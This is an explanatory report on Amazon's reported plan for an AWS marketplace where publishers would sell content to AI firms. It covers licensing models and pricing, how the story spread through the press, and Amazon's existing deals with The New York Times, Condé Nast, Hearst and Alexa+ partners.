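# Amazon's reported AWS marketplace for publishers to sell content to AI firms

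## How AI firms get publishers' content and what AWS sells

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon had told publishing executives about a plan for a marketplace where publishers could sell their content to firms that offer AI products. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the report. The trade in content for AI is still new. British book and journal publishers had begun to license work for AI training by 2023, according to Publishers Association findings in UKSG's *Content Superpower* (2026). Buyers and sellers have not yet settled on a usual unit of sale or price. The buyers include companies that build AI models and companies whose products run on another company's models.

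### Training and grounding

AI firms use published text in two main ways. The first is training, which sets a model's parameters before its release. Parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and they start out random. Developers show the model examples, measure how well it does on them and adjust the numbers to improve the result, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains. They repeat this process many times. A novel used in training influences the numbers, but the model does not look up the novel when someone later asks it a question. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that HarperCollins has sold books for training at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author.

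Grounding means fetching content when a user asks a question and basing the answer on it. Engineers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of a user who asks which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, can write a few search queries, send them to an outside search engine, retrieve the full text of the top results, including articles from CBS and Billboard, and answer from them. A model whose training data predates the ceremony has no other source for the answer. Web consultant Martin Alderson told the trade publication Digiday for *WTF is AI 'grounding' licensing* that training data can be up to six months old.

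Training and grounding call for different licences. For training, the AI firm needs to obtain the text only once. After that, the publisher has no practical way to remove it from the model, and there is no further use that anyone could easily count, so a single payment is the obvious arrangement. However, large developers often keep their training datasets for later projects, so a careful licence will specify whether the firm may also use the copy for its next model. Grounding requires continuing access because the AI firm wants new articles and corrections as they are published. The publisher can cut off that access when the payments stop, and a server can log each fetch.

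Deals have been moving towards this second kind. The newsletter Media and the Machine counted two deals for live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025 (*AI Content Licensing Deals*, 2026). Some critics think publishers concede too much if they treat grounding as a separate market. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), the media scholar Courtney Radsch argues that retrieval would be useless without a model that had already learned from publishers' text, so charging only for retrieval treats the earlier copying as a donation. Her argument concerns how much publishers are owed, and selling a copy still differs in practice from selling access.

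### Three routes to the content

The cheapest way for AI firms to get publishers' content is to collect pages from the open web without paying. An AI bot, a program that fetches web pages for an AI firm or AI agent, visits a site much as a search engine's crawler does and saves what it finds. Publishers can post instructions telling bots to stay away, but compliance is voluntary, and courts are still deciding when such copying needs permission. Most publishers have no paid arrangement with AI firms. Price (2026) reports in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* that local newspapers, regional broadcasters and outlets that publish in languages other than English are largely missing from the paid market.

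A direct deal is a licence that one publisher negotiates with one AI firm. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) put the number of licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies at about 280 in April 2026. OpenAI has agreements with roughly 35 publishers, by Price's figures. Among the largest deals, News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth $250 million, and People Inc. receives at least $16 million a year from OpenAI. Most contracts are confidential, so a publisher negotiating its first deal has little idea what other publishers got.

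Direct deals suit large parties. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah, 2026) says they provide predictable revenue and spare both sides from negotiating every transaction. It also notes that a bulk licence prices a whole archive at one rate, so valuable technical documentation sells for the same price as commodity news, and that the model does not scale to thousands of small publishers. *Aegon* (2026), a proposal for a licensing protocol, says each contract takes months to negotiate. Small buyers may also be excluded, as ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) warns that only a few large AI corporations will probably be able to afford high-quality data on these terms.

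The third route is a marketplace, where many publishers offer content and many AI firms can buy it without negotiating each purchase from scratch. Startups such as TollBit and ProRata run services of this general kind, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare lets sites charge bots for access, and Microsoft opened a marketplace for publishers in February 2026. Some of these services charge when a bot obtains a page, and others charge when the content contributes to an answer.

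### Flat fees and usage-based payment

A flat fee is a payment that the two sides fix in advance, whatever the use. Usage-based payment rises with how much the AI firm uses the content. Suppose a trade magazine and an AI firm both expect the firm's assistant to fetch the magazine's articles five million times next year. They could agree on a flat fee of $100,000, or on 2 cents a fetch, and if the forecast is right it makes no difference which. They could also mix the two, with $50,000 guaranteed and 1 cent a fetch on top. The magazine's income then depends on how wrong the forecast is:

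| Fetches in the year | Flat fee | 2 cents a fetch | $50,000 plus 1 cent a fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 5 million | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 12 million | $100,000 | $240,000 | $170,000 |

With a flat fee, the AI firm carries the risk of low demand. It pays the equivalent of 10 cents per article fetched in the bad year and less than a cent in the good year, when the magazine earns nothing extra from the higher demand. Usage-based payment shifts the risk to the magazine, which earns more if demand surges and less if users aren't interested in its subject. Under the mixed contract, the two share the risk.

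When an AI firm pays a publisher each time it fetches an article, the firm has some control over the bill. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive told Digiday that publishers see AI systems fetch the same piece thousands of times a day, but he acknowledged that AI firms might eventually learn to manage with a single fetch. That would reduce publishers' income. A contract can instead require payment each time an article informs an answer, which is how The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) describes the programme run by the AI search company Perplexity. Storing a copy would not then reduce the bill, but the publisher's own servers do not record when an article informs an answer, so the publisher has to rely on records kept by the AI firm or an intermediary.

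Publishers have been pressing for payments that grow with use, although upfront deals have been the norm, Publishers Weekly noted in February 2026. Publishers that now have usage-based income have found it hard to plan around. Executives at USA Today Co. warned investors that AI revenue would be "lumpy or unpredictable" in the short term, according to Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain* (2026).

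AI firms often pay flat fees for training and usage-based fees for grounding, but not always. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI covers new articles as well as old ones, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas class it among the licences that give time-limited access for a fixed sum. HarperCollins's $5,000 a title is also a flat fee, because the price of each book stays the same however heavily the developer uses it, even though the total rises with the number of books.

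### What a marketplace adds

If 50 publishers and 20 AI firms all want to trade with one another, they need 1,000 direct deals, but only 70 sign-ups through a marketplace with standard terms. This reduction in the number of agreements is most of the case for marketplaces. The AI firm searches one catalogue and accepts a licence that its lawyers have already read. The operator meters what each buyer takes, sends one bill and passes the money on to the publishers. Metering also helps publishers because they often cannot tell how frequently AI firms use their work, and many of the new intermediaries aim to provide that information.

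Standard terms may also reassure buyers who worry about copyright claims. Digiday's *The case for and against publisher content marketplaces* suggests that an industry-backed definition of cleared rights would make a marketplace safer to buy from. A harder problem is that buyers cannot judge a text without examining it, and by then they may already have a copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox and see it as one reason brokers become important in data markets. An operator could ease this problem by providing samples or figures on how much other buyers used a source.

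A simulation by Archer and colleagues suggests that a marketplace that standardises on one list price could leave a good deal of money uncollected. They simulated selling 8,939 articles from Hardwareluxx, a German technology site, to AI bots. On the articles they held back for testing, a single price for everything earned $160, while prices that software had tailored to the articles' subject matter earned $264. The dollar amounts don't show what an AI firm would really pay, because the researchers assumed the simulated buyers' budgets, setting them at 0.4 cents for every time real AI bots had viewed the article.

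A marketplace cannot supply buyers by itself. The media consultant Scott Messer told Digiday that every publisher favours marketplaces, but that they "mean nothing until there's real revenue". An AI firm that can collect the same pages for free needs some other reason to sign up.

### AWS and the case for a cloud broker

In the third quarter of 2026, AWS brought in less than 25% of Amazon's sales but more than 60% of its operating income. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that AWS's net sales rose 39.3% from a year earlier to $45.98 billion. AWS's operating income was $17.77 billion, out of the $28.1 billion that Amazon (2026) reported for the whole company.

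Publishers Weekly reported that the slides behind the February report grouped the marketplace with two AWS products, Bedrock and Quick Suite. Bedrock lets customers use AI models from Amazon and other firms, including Anthropic, Meta and Mistral AI, without running the models themselves. It also has tools for grounding answers in documents that a customer supplies. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Documentation*, the software splits the documents into blocks and stores each one in a numerical form that it can search by meaning. When a question comes in, it finds the relevant blocks, adds them to the model's instructions and cites them in the answer. The documents are typically the customer's own, but the same tools could in principle be used with licensed journalism.

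Quick Suite is for office workers rather than software developers. AWS made it generally available in October 2025 as a set of AI assistants that draw on a company's documents and the public internet, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Quick Suite* (2025). It grew out of QuickSight, an older tool for charts and business data, and AWS now calls it Quick. One feature researches a question across the web and the customer's files and produces a report with citations, so the product is another natural outlet for paid content.

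A cloud company has several reasons to broker this trade. It may already host both the buyer and the seller. Anthropic runs on data centres and custom chips that AWS built for it, and Amazon has committed $8 billion to the firm, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). If a publisher also keeps its website or archive on AWS, AWS already has accounts and billing in place for both. Possible buyers also include the many businesses that use Bedrock to build AI products on other firms' models and are too small to negotiate with a newspaper group.

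Amazon will probably gain more from heavier use of its cloud platform than from the content sales themselves. Digiday reached this conclusion about both Amazon and Microsoft, and one publishing executive told it, "This is becoming a cloud fight." A bank that can ground its assistant in licensed financial news on Bedrock has one more reason to run the assistant there, and AWS earns money on the computing whether or not it takes a cut of the licence. Its interests may differ from the publishers', because a company that profits mainly from computing has some reason to want content to be cheap. Radsch raises a related worry about Google and Microsoft, which build AI products that draw readers away from publishers while also controlling the channels through which publishers might be paid. Amazon would be in a similar position, since it makes its own AI models and, by running the marketplace, could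 see what rival AI firms pay for an archive that it might want to license itself.

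## What The Information reported and how Amazon answered

### The report of 9 February 2026

The Information published "Amazon Discusses AI Content Marketplace With Publishers" at 3:34 p.m. Pacific time on 9 February 2026, the day before AWS was due to host a conference for publishers in New York. Citing two people who had spoken with Amazon about the project, Catherine Perloff and Erin Woo reported that Amazon had indicated to publishing executives that it planned to launch a marketplace. Perloff regularly covers AWS. In the previous nine days she had written about the shake-up of its AI product leadership and, with two colleagues, about Amazon's talks with OpenAI.

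The people who "spoke with Amazon" were probably outsiders, such as publishing executives who heard about the idea in a meeting. They would know what Amazon told them, but not necessarily whether it had approved a budget, assigned engineers or chosen a date. Companies sometimes describe a possible product to customers to find out whether anyone wants it, and the word "discusses" in the headline is as consistent with that as with a firm plan.

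The article's other evidence was a set of slides that AWS had circulated before the conference. According to Reuters' *Amazon plans to launch AI content marketplace* (2026), the slides grouped a content marketplace with Bedrock and Quick Suite as products that publishers could use in their businesses. This sounds like sales material, and it suggests that AWS saw the marketplace as part of its AI product range. The slides don't show whether anyone had built the marketplace, since sales slides can include products that are still months away.

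Reuters attributed the account of the slides to the same two people, so the slides may not be independent evidence. Perloff and Woo could check their sources against the slides if they saw them, but if the sources only described them, the whole report depends on what two people remembered. The slides still add some evidence, because a casual remark is easier to mistake for a promise than a written line in a product list.

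Some of the background comes from sources other than The Information. The conference was the AWS Publishing Symposium, held at the company's New York office on 10 February. One of its three themes was "Monetizing content in the AI economy", according to *Join us at the AWS Publishing Symposium 2026*, a page from DataDome, a bot-blocking company that sent staff to the event. AWS advertised a panel on how publishers could earn money from their content while bots were scraping their sites to train models and answer questions. Its topics included content licensing, content marketplaces and pay-per-crawl, which means charging a bot for each page it fetches. AWS was therefore openly discussing content marketplaces with publishers that day. But the speakers could have been talking about marketplaces that other companies already ran, so the panel topic doesn't establish that AWS had a product of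 its own.

AWS announced nothing at the symposium. One attendee had expected to hear more about the marketplace, according to Digiday's *Turning scraped content into paid assets*, a briefing published two days later. That expectation may have come from the slides or from the story published the evening before, so it adds little evidence that the plan existed. The lack of an announcement counts against an imminent launch, because AWS had gathered many of the sellers it would need and had put making money from AI on the agenda.

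### How Amazon pitched the idea

Little is public about what Amazon told publishers. They would be able to sell their content to firms offering AI products, and the marketplace would be one of several AWS products for their businesses. The usual reason given for buyers to use such a marketplace is that AI companies want premium content, meaning edited, often paywalled or archived material whose owner expects payment. That wording cannot be traced to Amazon, since it does not appear in the company's statement or in the summaries of the slides. Readers could easily attribute the argument to Amazon because press accounts tended to discuss its plan alongside Microsoft's.

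The nearest traceable source is Microsoft, which introduced its own marketplace six days before the report. In Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), executive Tim Frank promised AI systems "scaled access to premium content" and wrote that such content had improved the company's Copilot assistant's answers in tests. Digiday then covered Amazon and Microsoft in one briefing and quoted another Microsoft executive, Nikhil Kolar, on the benefits of premium content.

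A subheading in *Amazon plans AI licensing platform for publishers via AWS* (Gülen, 2026) says Amazon wants to give publishers a "transparent economic framework". Further down, the article correctly attributes the phrase to Microsoft, which used it in the 3 February post.

The closest AWS came to an on-record pitch was before the report, when Stephanie Layser, who heads the AWS team for publishers' advertising technology, discussed content licensing in AdExchanger's *Talking AI Risks And Rewards For Publishers With AWS’s Stephanie Layser*. The interview is undated, but Layser was reacting to Cloudflare's decision to make AI scraping opt-in, which puts it at about July 2025. Asked how publishers could control the server costs that AI bots were causing, Layser said that licensing would continue to be a big area and that "eventually there will be a marketplace" for valuing individual pieces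 of content for use in large language models, the models behind chatbots.

Layser compared this with online advertising, where advertisers bid for space through automated buying software and use measurement to value each slot. The same approach in publishing would give each article its own value. This is more specific about pricing than the published accounts of the slides, but Layser was making a prediction about the industry and did not say that AWS would run the marketplace.

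On quality, Layser told AdExchanger only that good content costs money to produce, which is about publishers' expenses rather than what AI companies want. Layser was franker about AWS's own interest: "anything that can help our customers make more money is good for us." That would be reason enough for AWS to raise the idea with publishers, even before it knew whether AI firms would buy.

### Amazon's reply

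PetaPixel's *Amazon May Launch Marketplace for Publishers to Sell Content to AI Firms* (2026) has the fullest text of Amazon's statement. A spokesperson said that Amazon had "long-lasting, innovative relationships with publishers" across many areas of its business, including AWS, Retail, Advertising, AGI and Alexa. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is the group that develops Amazon's own AI models, and Alexa is the company's voice assistant. The spokesperson added that Amazon was always innovating with publishers but had "nothing specific to share on this subject at this time".

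The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that Amazon was working on a marketplace, and did not say that the reporters had misunderstood the slides. The remarks about relationships and innovation would be true whether or not the marketplace existed, and "at this time" leaves open the possibility of a later announcement.

Amazon did not deny the report, which is weak evidence that it was right. Amazon was about to meet with publishers, so it had some reason to correct their expectations if the story was wrong. But large companies often decline to discuss unreleased products, whether or not the story is true. If Amazon always does this, its reply is almost no evidence either way.

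The spokesperson's list of businesses is also weak evidence that Amazon would buy content through the marketplace as well as run it. The list includes AGI and Alexa, the parts of Amazon with the most obvious use for publishers' text, but the spokesperson was naming five areas where Amazon already works with publishers.

PetaPixel says that the spokesperson gave the statement to The Information, while Publishers Weekly says it went to Reuters. The wording is so similar across outlets that Amazon probably sent one prepared reply to everyone who asked.

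### How the story changed in the retelling

The Khaleej Times in Dubai published the Reuters version of the story at 8:07 the next morning, local time, less than five hours after the original appeared. Reuters kept close to The Information's article and added Amazon's reply. Other outlets changed how certain the story sounded or described features of the marketplace, including PYMNTS in *Amazon Considers AI Content Marketplace for Publishers*, the technology site The Keyword, and Hypebeast in *Amazon Could Launch an AI Content Marketplace for Publishers*.

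| Account | Description of Amazon's plan | What the account added |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | "planning to launch" | (original report) |
| Reuters | "planning to launch" | Amazon's reply |
| Publishers Weekly | planning to announce | An announcement "this week" |
| PetaPixel | "considering launching" | A longer version of Amazon's reply |
| PYMNTS | "in discussions" | Background on Amazon's existing deals |
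| Gülen | "exploring the creation" | Microsoft's phrase, credited to Amazon |
| The Keyword | "planning to launch" | Registration of content and licensing terms set by publishers |
| Hypebeast | "exploring" | Registration, publisher-set terms and usage-based payment |

"Considering" and "exploring" are weaker than what Perloff and Woo wrote. They may still be reasonable descriptions of the evidence, since the sources could report only what Amazon had told them. But PetaPixel attributes "considering" to The Information, so anyone who reads only PetaPixel would think the original reporters were more cautious than they were.

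Publishers Weekly, by contrast, went too far in claiming that an announcement would come "this week." Most likely, someone connected the slides with the date of the conference and assumed that AWS would unveil the marketplace there. That was a natural guess, and at least one person at the event seems to have expected something similar. By Thursday, Digiday was reporting that details remained scarce.

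The added features are more misleading because they make an outline look like a finished design. The Keyword wrote that, "according to the report", publishers would register their content and set licensing terms on the platform. Reuters and PetaPixel mention neither feature in their summaries of the same report. Digiday, which covers publishing closely, could say only that publishers would provide the supply and AI developers the demand. However, Microsoft had just described a marketplace in which publishers would set the terms.

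The Keyword also speculated that a developer using Bedrock could browse licensed datasets, buy the rights and use the material without leaving AWS. It first said the plan "could mean" this, then gave the same idea in a closing question-and-answer summary as the answer to how the marketplace would work for developers.

Usage-based payment seems to have entered the story in a similar way. The Information reported that publishers had been pushing for it in their dispute with AI companies. The summary at the top of Hypebeast's article described it as part of the proposed platform. Amazon may well choose usage-based payment if it opens a marketplace, but the publishers' demand for it isn't evidence of what Amazon has decided.

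AWS circulated the slides ahead of an event for outsiders, and PYMNTS describes them as a preview for publishers. They therefore show what AWS was willing to tell its customers, and AWS may have presented the plan to them more confidently than its engineers would have. The Keyword and Hypebeast both called the slides "internal", which might wrongly suggest that they revealed a plan Amazon wanted to keep secret.

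There is also less evidence than the number of articles suggests. Hypebeast attributed its account to "multiple reports" and listed four sources, but at least two of them, PYMNTS and Publishers Weekly, were summarising The Information. Digiday wrote that Microsoft "and latterly Amazon" had "stepped into the fray", as if the two were at the same stage. Microsoft had a marketplace with named participants, while Amazon had some slides and had talked to publishers.

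There is good evidence that AWS discussed a marketplace with publishers in early 2026. Two people described the conversations to experienced reporters, AWS had put the subject on its conference programme, and one of its executives had predicted such a marketplace months earlier. The evidence that Amazon had committed to launching one is much weaker, because it depends on how accurately the two people understood Amazon's intentions and whether Amazon had settled on them when it described them.

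### What remained unsaid

Neither the press accounts nor Amazon's statement gave a launch date or a price for the content, or identified who would set the price. Publishers could name their own prices, Amazon could impose a standard rate, or buyers could bid as they do for advertising space. Publishers that set their own prices could refuse to sell cheaply, but under a standard rate their only choice might be whether to take part.

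Amazon's commission was also unknown. If an AI firm paid 2 cents to fetch an article and AWS kept 20%, the publisher would receive 1.6 cents. AWS might instead charge no commission and profit only from selling computing to the buyers. Publishers would need to know the commission to compare the marketplace with a direct deal.

The accounts named no publisher that had agreed to sell through the marketplace and no AI firm that had agreed to buy. When Microsoft introduced its own marketplace, it named seven publishing partners and one outside buyer, Yahoo. It is unclear whether Amazon would admit AI firms that run their products on a rival's cloud. Restricting sales to AWS customers would do more to promote AWS, but it would give publishers fewer potential buyers.

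The largest gap concerns what AI firms could do with the content. The Information mentioned both training and answering users' questions, but only when describing the wider dispute between publishers and AI companies. The marketplace's grouping with Bedrock and Quick Suite suggests grounding, which both products support, but Bedrock customers can also use text to train some models further. A publisher might be willing to sell access for grounding but not a copy for training.

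### Status in early December 2026

No launch, pilot or cancellation of the reported marketplace had become public by 6 December 2026, almost ten months after the report. AWS had just held re:Invent, its main annual conference and an obvious occasion for an announcement, in Las Vegas in the week beginning 30 November. Its marketplace news there concerned AWS Marketplace, an existing online store where businesses buy software from other companies, not the reported marketplace for publishers' content.

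Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* that customers in the United States can now buy selected software from that store with an email address and a credit card, without opening an AWS account. AI agents can buy there too. Shao (2026) had reported this feature on 19 November in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, explaining that a company gives its agent a budget and rules for choosing software. On 4 December, Albertson (2026) linked the store's growth to interest in AI agents in *Software growth*, with listings passing 3,400. The coverage was about software, though a store with automated buyers and billing could presumably sell articles too.

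Amazon may still be pursuing the idea despite the absence of news. AWS makes many smaller announcements at re:Invent, and a company can test a marketplace with a few publishers under confidentiality agreements. Digiday reported that Microsoft's pilot had been running for six months before Yahoo joined as its first outside buyer. Still, ten months is a long time for a product that was supposedly about to be announced in February. Brookings cites Cloudflare and Microsoft as examples of large technology firms offering publishers marketplaces and related tools, and does not mention Amazon.

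AWS did launch a different way for publishers to earn money from AI companies. AI traffic monetization, announced on 15 June (AWS, 2026), lets a website charge AI bots for each request. It seems unlikely to be the marketplace from the February slides under another name, because it is a form of pay-per-crawl, and AWS listed pay-per-crawl and content marketplaces as separate topics in the published programme for its February symposium. AWS may have decided that charging bots was enough, or it may have built that part first.

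## What Amazon's own deals with publishers show

Amazon was licensing publishers' content for its AI products well before the February slides. Several publishers have confirmed their contracts, so the deals are better evidence of what Amazon wants than a product list in a slide deck. But only one price has become public, and it came from anonymous sources.

### The New York Times agreement

On 29 May 2025 The New York Times announced a multi-year licence with Amazon, its first with an AI company. It covers the newspaper's journalism, its cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). Amazon can show "summaries and short excerpts" in real time in products such as Alexa, according to a Times statement quoted in The Star's *New York Times partners with Amazon for first AI licensing deal* (2025). The same contract covers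 training as well as this kind of grounding, so Amazon can also use the content to train its own foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its AI products.

The Times's deal with Amazon leaves out Wirecutter, the newspaper's product-review site. When Axios asked why, a spokesperson said only that "Amazon and Wirecutter have a longstanding relationship." Wirecutter earns referral fees when readers buy what it recommends, so the Times may have worried that an Amazon assistant would repeat the recommendations without Wirecutter earning the fees. If so, the Times was already withholding the content whose revenue a licence was most likely to reduce.

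Neither company announced a price. Two months later The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished by To Vima, that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year, citing people familiar with the matter. The Journal put this at nearly 1% of the Times's revenue in 2024. The New York Times Company reported revenue of $2,585.9 million for that year, which gives:

- $20 million ÷ $2,585.9 million = 0.77%
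- $25 million ÷ $2,585.9 million = 0.97%

Revenue grew to $2,824.9 million in 2025, and a full year's fee from Amazon would have been 0.71% to 0.88% of that. The fee belongs under "affiliate, licensing and other" revenue, which came to $308.1 million that year, and it would have been 6.5% to 8.1% of that category.

The Times's quarterly results are consistent with the reported price. The agreement began at the end of May, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Adds 230,000 Digital Subscribers in 2nd Quarter* (2025), so July to September was its first full quarter. At the reported rate, Amazon would have owed $5 million to $6.25 million for that quarter. RTTNews reported that affiliate, licensing and other revenue rose 7.9% to $73.9 million in the same period, an increase of about $5.4 million. This is only a rough check, because that category also includes Wirecutter's referral fees, commercial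 printing and rent from the headquarters building.

The length of the contract is also undisclosed, but figures in the Times's annual report suggest it is roughly three years. At the end of 2025 the Times expected about $135 million of further revenue from licensing and certain advertising contracts that last more than a year, with $95 million to be recorded in 2026, $27 million in 2027 and $13 million from 2028 through 2030. If Amazon's fee is in that total, the 2027 figure is large enough to include a full year of it, but the $13 million for the next three years is not. Amazon's commitment would then end by about the summer of 2028. The estimate would be wrong if the Times records the revenue unevenly, for instance by booking a large share when it hands over its archive.

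The Journal's sources said that the Times receives cash, which isn't true of every AI deal. Under Axios's agreement with OpenAI, for example, OpenAI helps fund local newsrooms and provides AI tools. Amazon could easily have offered a publisher cloud computing instead of some of the money. The annual cash payment looks like a flat fee, although the $5 million range could allow for yearly increases or a part that varies with use.

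Amazon's annual payment to the Times falls between those in OpenAI's deals with News Corp and Axel Springer. News Corp's deal is reportedly worth $250 million over five years, an average of $50 million a year. Axel Springer, which owns Business Insider and Politico, has a three-year deal worth at least $25 million to $30 million, or about $8 million to $10 million a year. But the contracts allow different uses of different archives, so they don't establish a going rate.

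The Times declined to explain why it made a deal with Amazon while suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, but others have suggested possible reasons. In Digiday's *Amazon and The New York Times’ AI deal signals a new wave*, an executive at another publisher said that Amazon mainly used its models for voice products and shopping, while Google's AI Mode and ChatGPT were more likely to take readers away from the Times. The lawyer Aaron Rubin said the deal also had a legal benefit, because a paid licence helps to show that a market for training content exists.

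By August 2026 the Times's agreement with Amazon was more than a year old, but investors still could not see how much it brought in. PPC Land (2026) reported that the Times's finance chief, Will Bardeen, said the company was pleased with its licensing business but did not break down the revenue. When an analyst raised reports that platforms were reconsidering AI licensing deals, chief executive Meredith Kopit Levien declined to discuss the company's position.

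### Condé Nast, Hearst and the Alexa+ partners

About six weeks after the Times announcement, Condé Nast and Hearst confirmed that they had licensed content for Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant. Both agreements run for several years, according to Digiday's *Condé Nast and Hearst strike Amazon AI licensing deals for Rufus*. Hearst's agreement covers its newspapers and magazines, including Good Housekeeping and Cosmopolitan. The companies have not disclosed the payments or whether Amazon may train models on the content.

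Rufus already had Amazon's product catalogue and information from around the web. Lifestyle magazines add editors' opinions about products, which are useful when a shopper asks for the best moisturiser for dry skin. Amazon was therefore buying content to help it sell products. An answer that leads to a sale earns Amazon money, unlike an answer about an election, so shopping content may be worth more to Amazon than to other AI firms.

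Amazon had signed up news publishers on a larger scale for Alexa+, the AI version of its voice assistant, unveiled in February 2025. MediaPost's *Conde Nast And Other Publishers To Leverage Amazon's New Alexa+* names 11 partners, including the Associated Press, Reuters, The Washington Post, Time, Forbes and USA Today, and mentions more than 200 other outlets. Alexa+ can draw on their content in real time, and can summarise Condé Nast's articles and link back to them. The financial terms are undisclosed.

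The figure of 200 probably overstates how many contracts Amazon negotiated. Digiday refers to more than 200 publishers, while MediaPost counts outlets, and one owner can bring in many outlets. The USA Today Network alone has over 200 local publications, according to its parent company, Gannett (now USA Today Co.). If most of the outlets came through a few large owners, Alexa+ is weaker evidence that Amazon can deal with small independent publishers.

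The Journal called the Times deal Amazon's first AI licence with a publisher, which seems to conflict with the earlier Alexa+ partnerships. Digiday also understood that at least one publisher had signed with Amazon in 2024. The Journal may have counted only licences that included training. If so, most of the Alexa+ partners sold access for answering questions and kept their training rights, but no published terms confirm this.

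| Publisher | Date | Product and use | Payment | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | May 2025 | Summaries and excerpts in Alexa and other products; training Amazon's models | Reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year, in cash | Exact term; any usage-based part |
| Condé Nast | About July 2025 | Answers in Rufus | Undisclosed | Exact term; training rights |
| Hearst | About July 2025 | Answers in Rufus, from newspapers and magazines | Undisclosed | Exact term; training rights |
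| Alexa+ news partners | February 2025 | Real-time answers in Alexa+ | Undisclosed | Number of contracts; terms; training rights |

Amazon has changed the products since the publishers signed. It launched a free web version of Alexa+ in February 2026, as PYMNTS noted. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) reports that in May the company combined Rufus and Alexa+ into a single service, Alexa for Shopping, and that more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025. Publishers on flat fees would not share in any growth from these changes, though those that licensed content for Rufus by name may have had grounds to ask for new terms, depending on how their contracts define the product. The web version also weakens one argument for choosing Amazon, because an assistant that answers on a screen competes more directly with a news site than a kitchen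 speaker does.

The only reported price in Amazon's own deals is an annual sum, and the other contracts could use almost any payment formula, so it is unclear whether any of the deals pay publishers by usage. The Times, Condé Nast and Hearst agreements all run for more than one year, so Amazon would not normally have had to renegotiate them before mid-2027.

### Buying for itself and selling to others

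Amazon is the customer in all these agreements. It knows which product will use the content, and it benefits from a low price and broad rights. In the reported marketplace, it would be an intermediary between publishers and other AI firms. Its first concern would be to get the two sides trading, and if it charged a commission, it would earn more from higher prices.

The direct deals would still give Amazon a head start. It already has contacts at many large publishers and must have some way of getting their new articles into Alexa+ quickly, and a marketplace needs both. But Amazon probably lacks the right to resell the articles. The Times described a licence for Amazon's products and models, which would not normally let AWS pass the articles on to a bank or a software company. AWS would have to ask each publisher for new permission, even where Amazon already pays for the content.

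AWS customers may benefit from Amazon's own deals with publishers. Digiday's *Media Briefing* points out that Amazon offers its Nova models on Bedrock. If Amazon trains a Nova model on Times journalism, every business that uses the model benefits without paying the Times, though the training doesn't let it retrieve new articles. A publisher that has already sold Amazon training rights would therefore mainly have access to current articles left to sell to Nova users, but it could sell both training rights and access to firms that build their own models.

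Selling to rivals would also make Alexa less distinctive, because competing assistants would have the same sources, such as recipes or product advice, that make Alexa more useful. Amazon would lose little if the publishers are free to license their work elsewhere, because competitors could then get it without Amazon's help. Amazon would at least earn something from the sale. It has also invested in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in that competitor's success.

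Publishers would face a wider range of buyers too. A newspaper may be happy to supply a voice assistant or a bank's internal research tool but not a chatbot that competes for its readers. The Times would presumably not want AWS to sell its archive to OpenAI while the two were in court. Letting publishers approve buyers one by one would solve this problem but bring back some of the negotiation that the marketplace was supposed to remove.

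### Listing content alongside a direct deal

Amazon's partners seem to have kept a good deal of freedom to license their content elsewhere, whereas an exclusive contract would prevent a publisher from listing. Condé Nast licensed its brands to OpenAI in August 2024, as Axios' *OpenAI strikes search deal with Condé Nast* (2024) reported, and AdExchanger (2025) lists Perplexity as another of its licensees. Of the seven publishers that joined Microsoft's marketplace at the start, all except People Inc. are named Alexa+ partners. USA Today Co. has gone furthest, as it also licenses content directly to Meta, according to USA TODAY Co., and offers content to businesses through a marketplace run by the data company Snowflake.

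This suggests that the Alexa+ and Rufus contracts don't stop publishers from selling through a competing cloud company. The contracts could still contain narrower restrictions, such as a ban on supplying other shopping assistants. The Times agreement may be stricter, since a buyer paying $20 million a year has more reason to ask for exclusivity.

A publisher without such restrictions could use the marketplace to sell to customers it could not profitably approach itself. A pharmaceutical company might pay a few thousand dollars a year to base its AI assistant's answers on a health magazine's articles, which is less than the lawyers' time on a separate contract would cost. These sales need not reduce what Amazon pays, because the pharmaceutical company and Alexa use the content for different purposes.

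The risk comes when the direct deal is up for renewal. Suppose Amazon pays a magazine group $3 million a year and its assistants fetch the group's articles 200 million times, or 1.5 cents a fetch. If the group lists the same articles at 1 cent, Amazon could buy the same access for $2 million and could reasonably argue for cutting the fee by a third. If other AI firms are buying at 3 cents, the group can ask for $6 million instead. A high list price with no sales would help much less, since Amazon would know nobody had paid it.

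The magazine group may not know which of these situations it is in unless its contract requires Amazon to report the 200 million fetches. A publisher would benefit from getting usage figures under its direct deal before it posts a price.

A most-favoured-customer clause would require a publisher to give Amazon any better price it offers another buyer, so one cheap listing could reduce the fee Amazon pays before the contract ends. It is not known whether Amazon's agreements contain such a clause.

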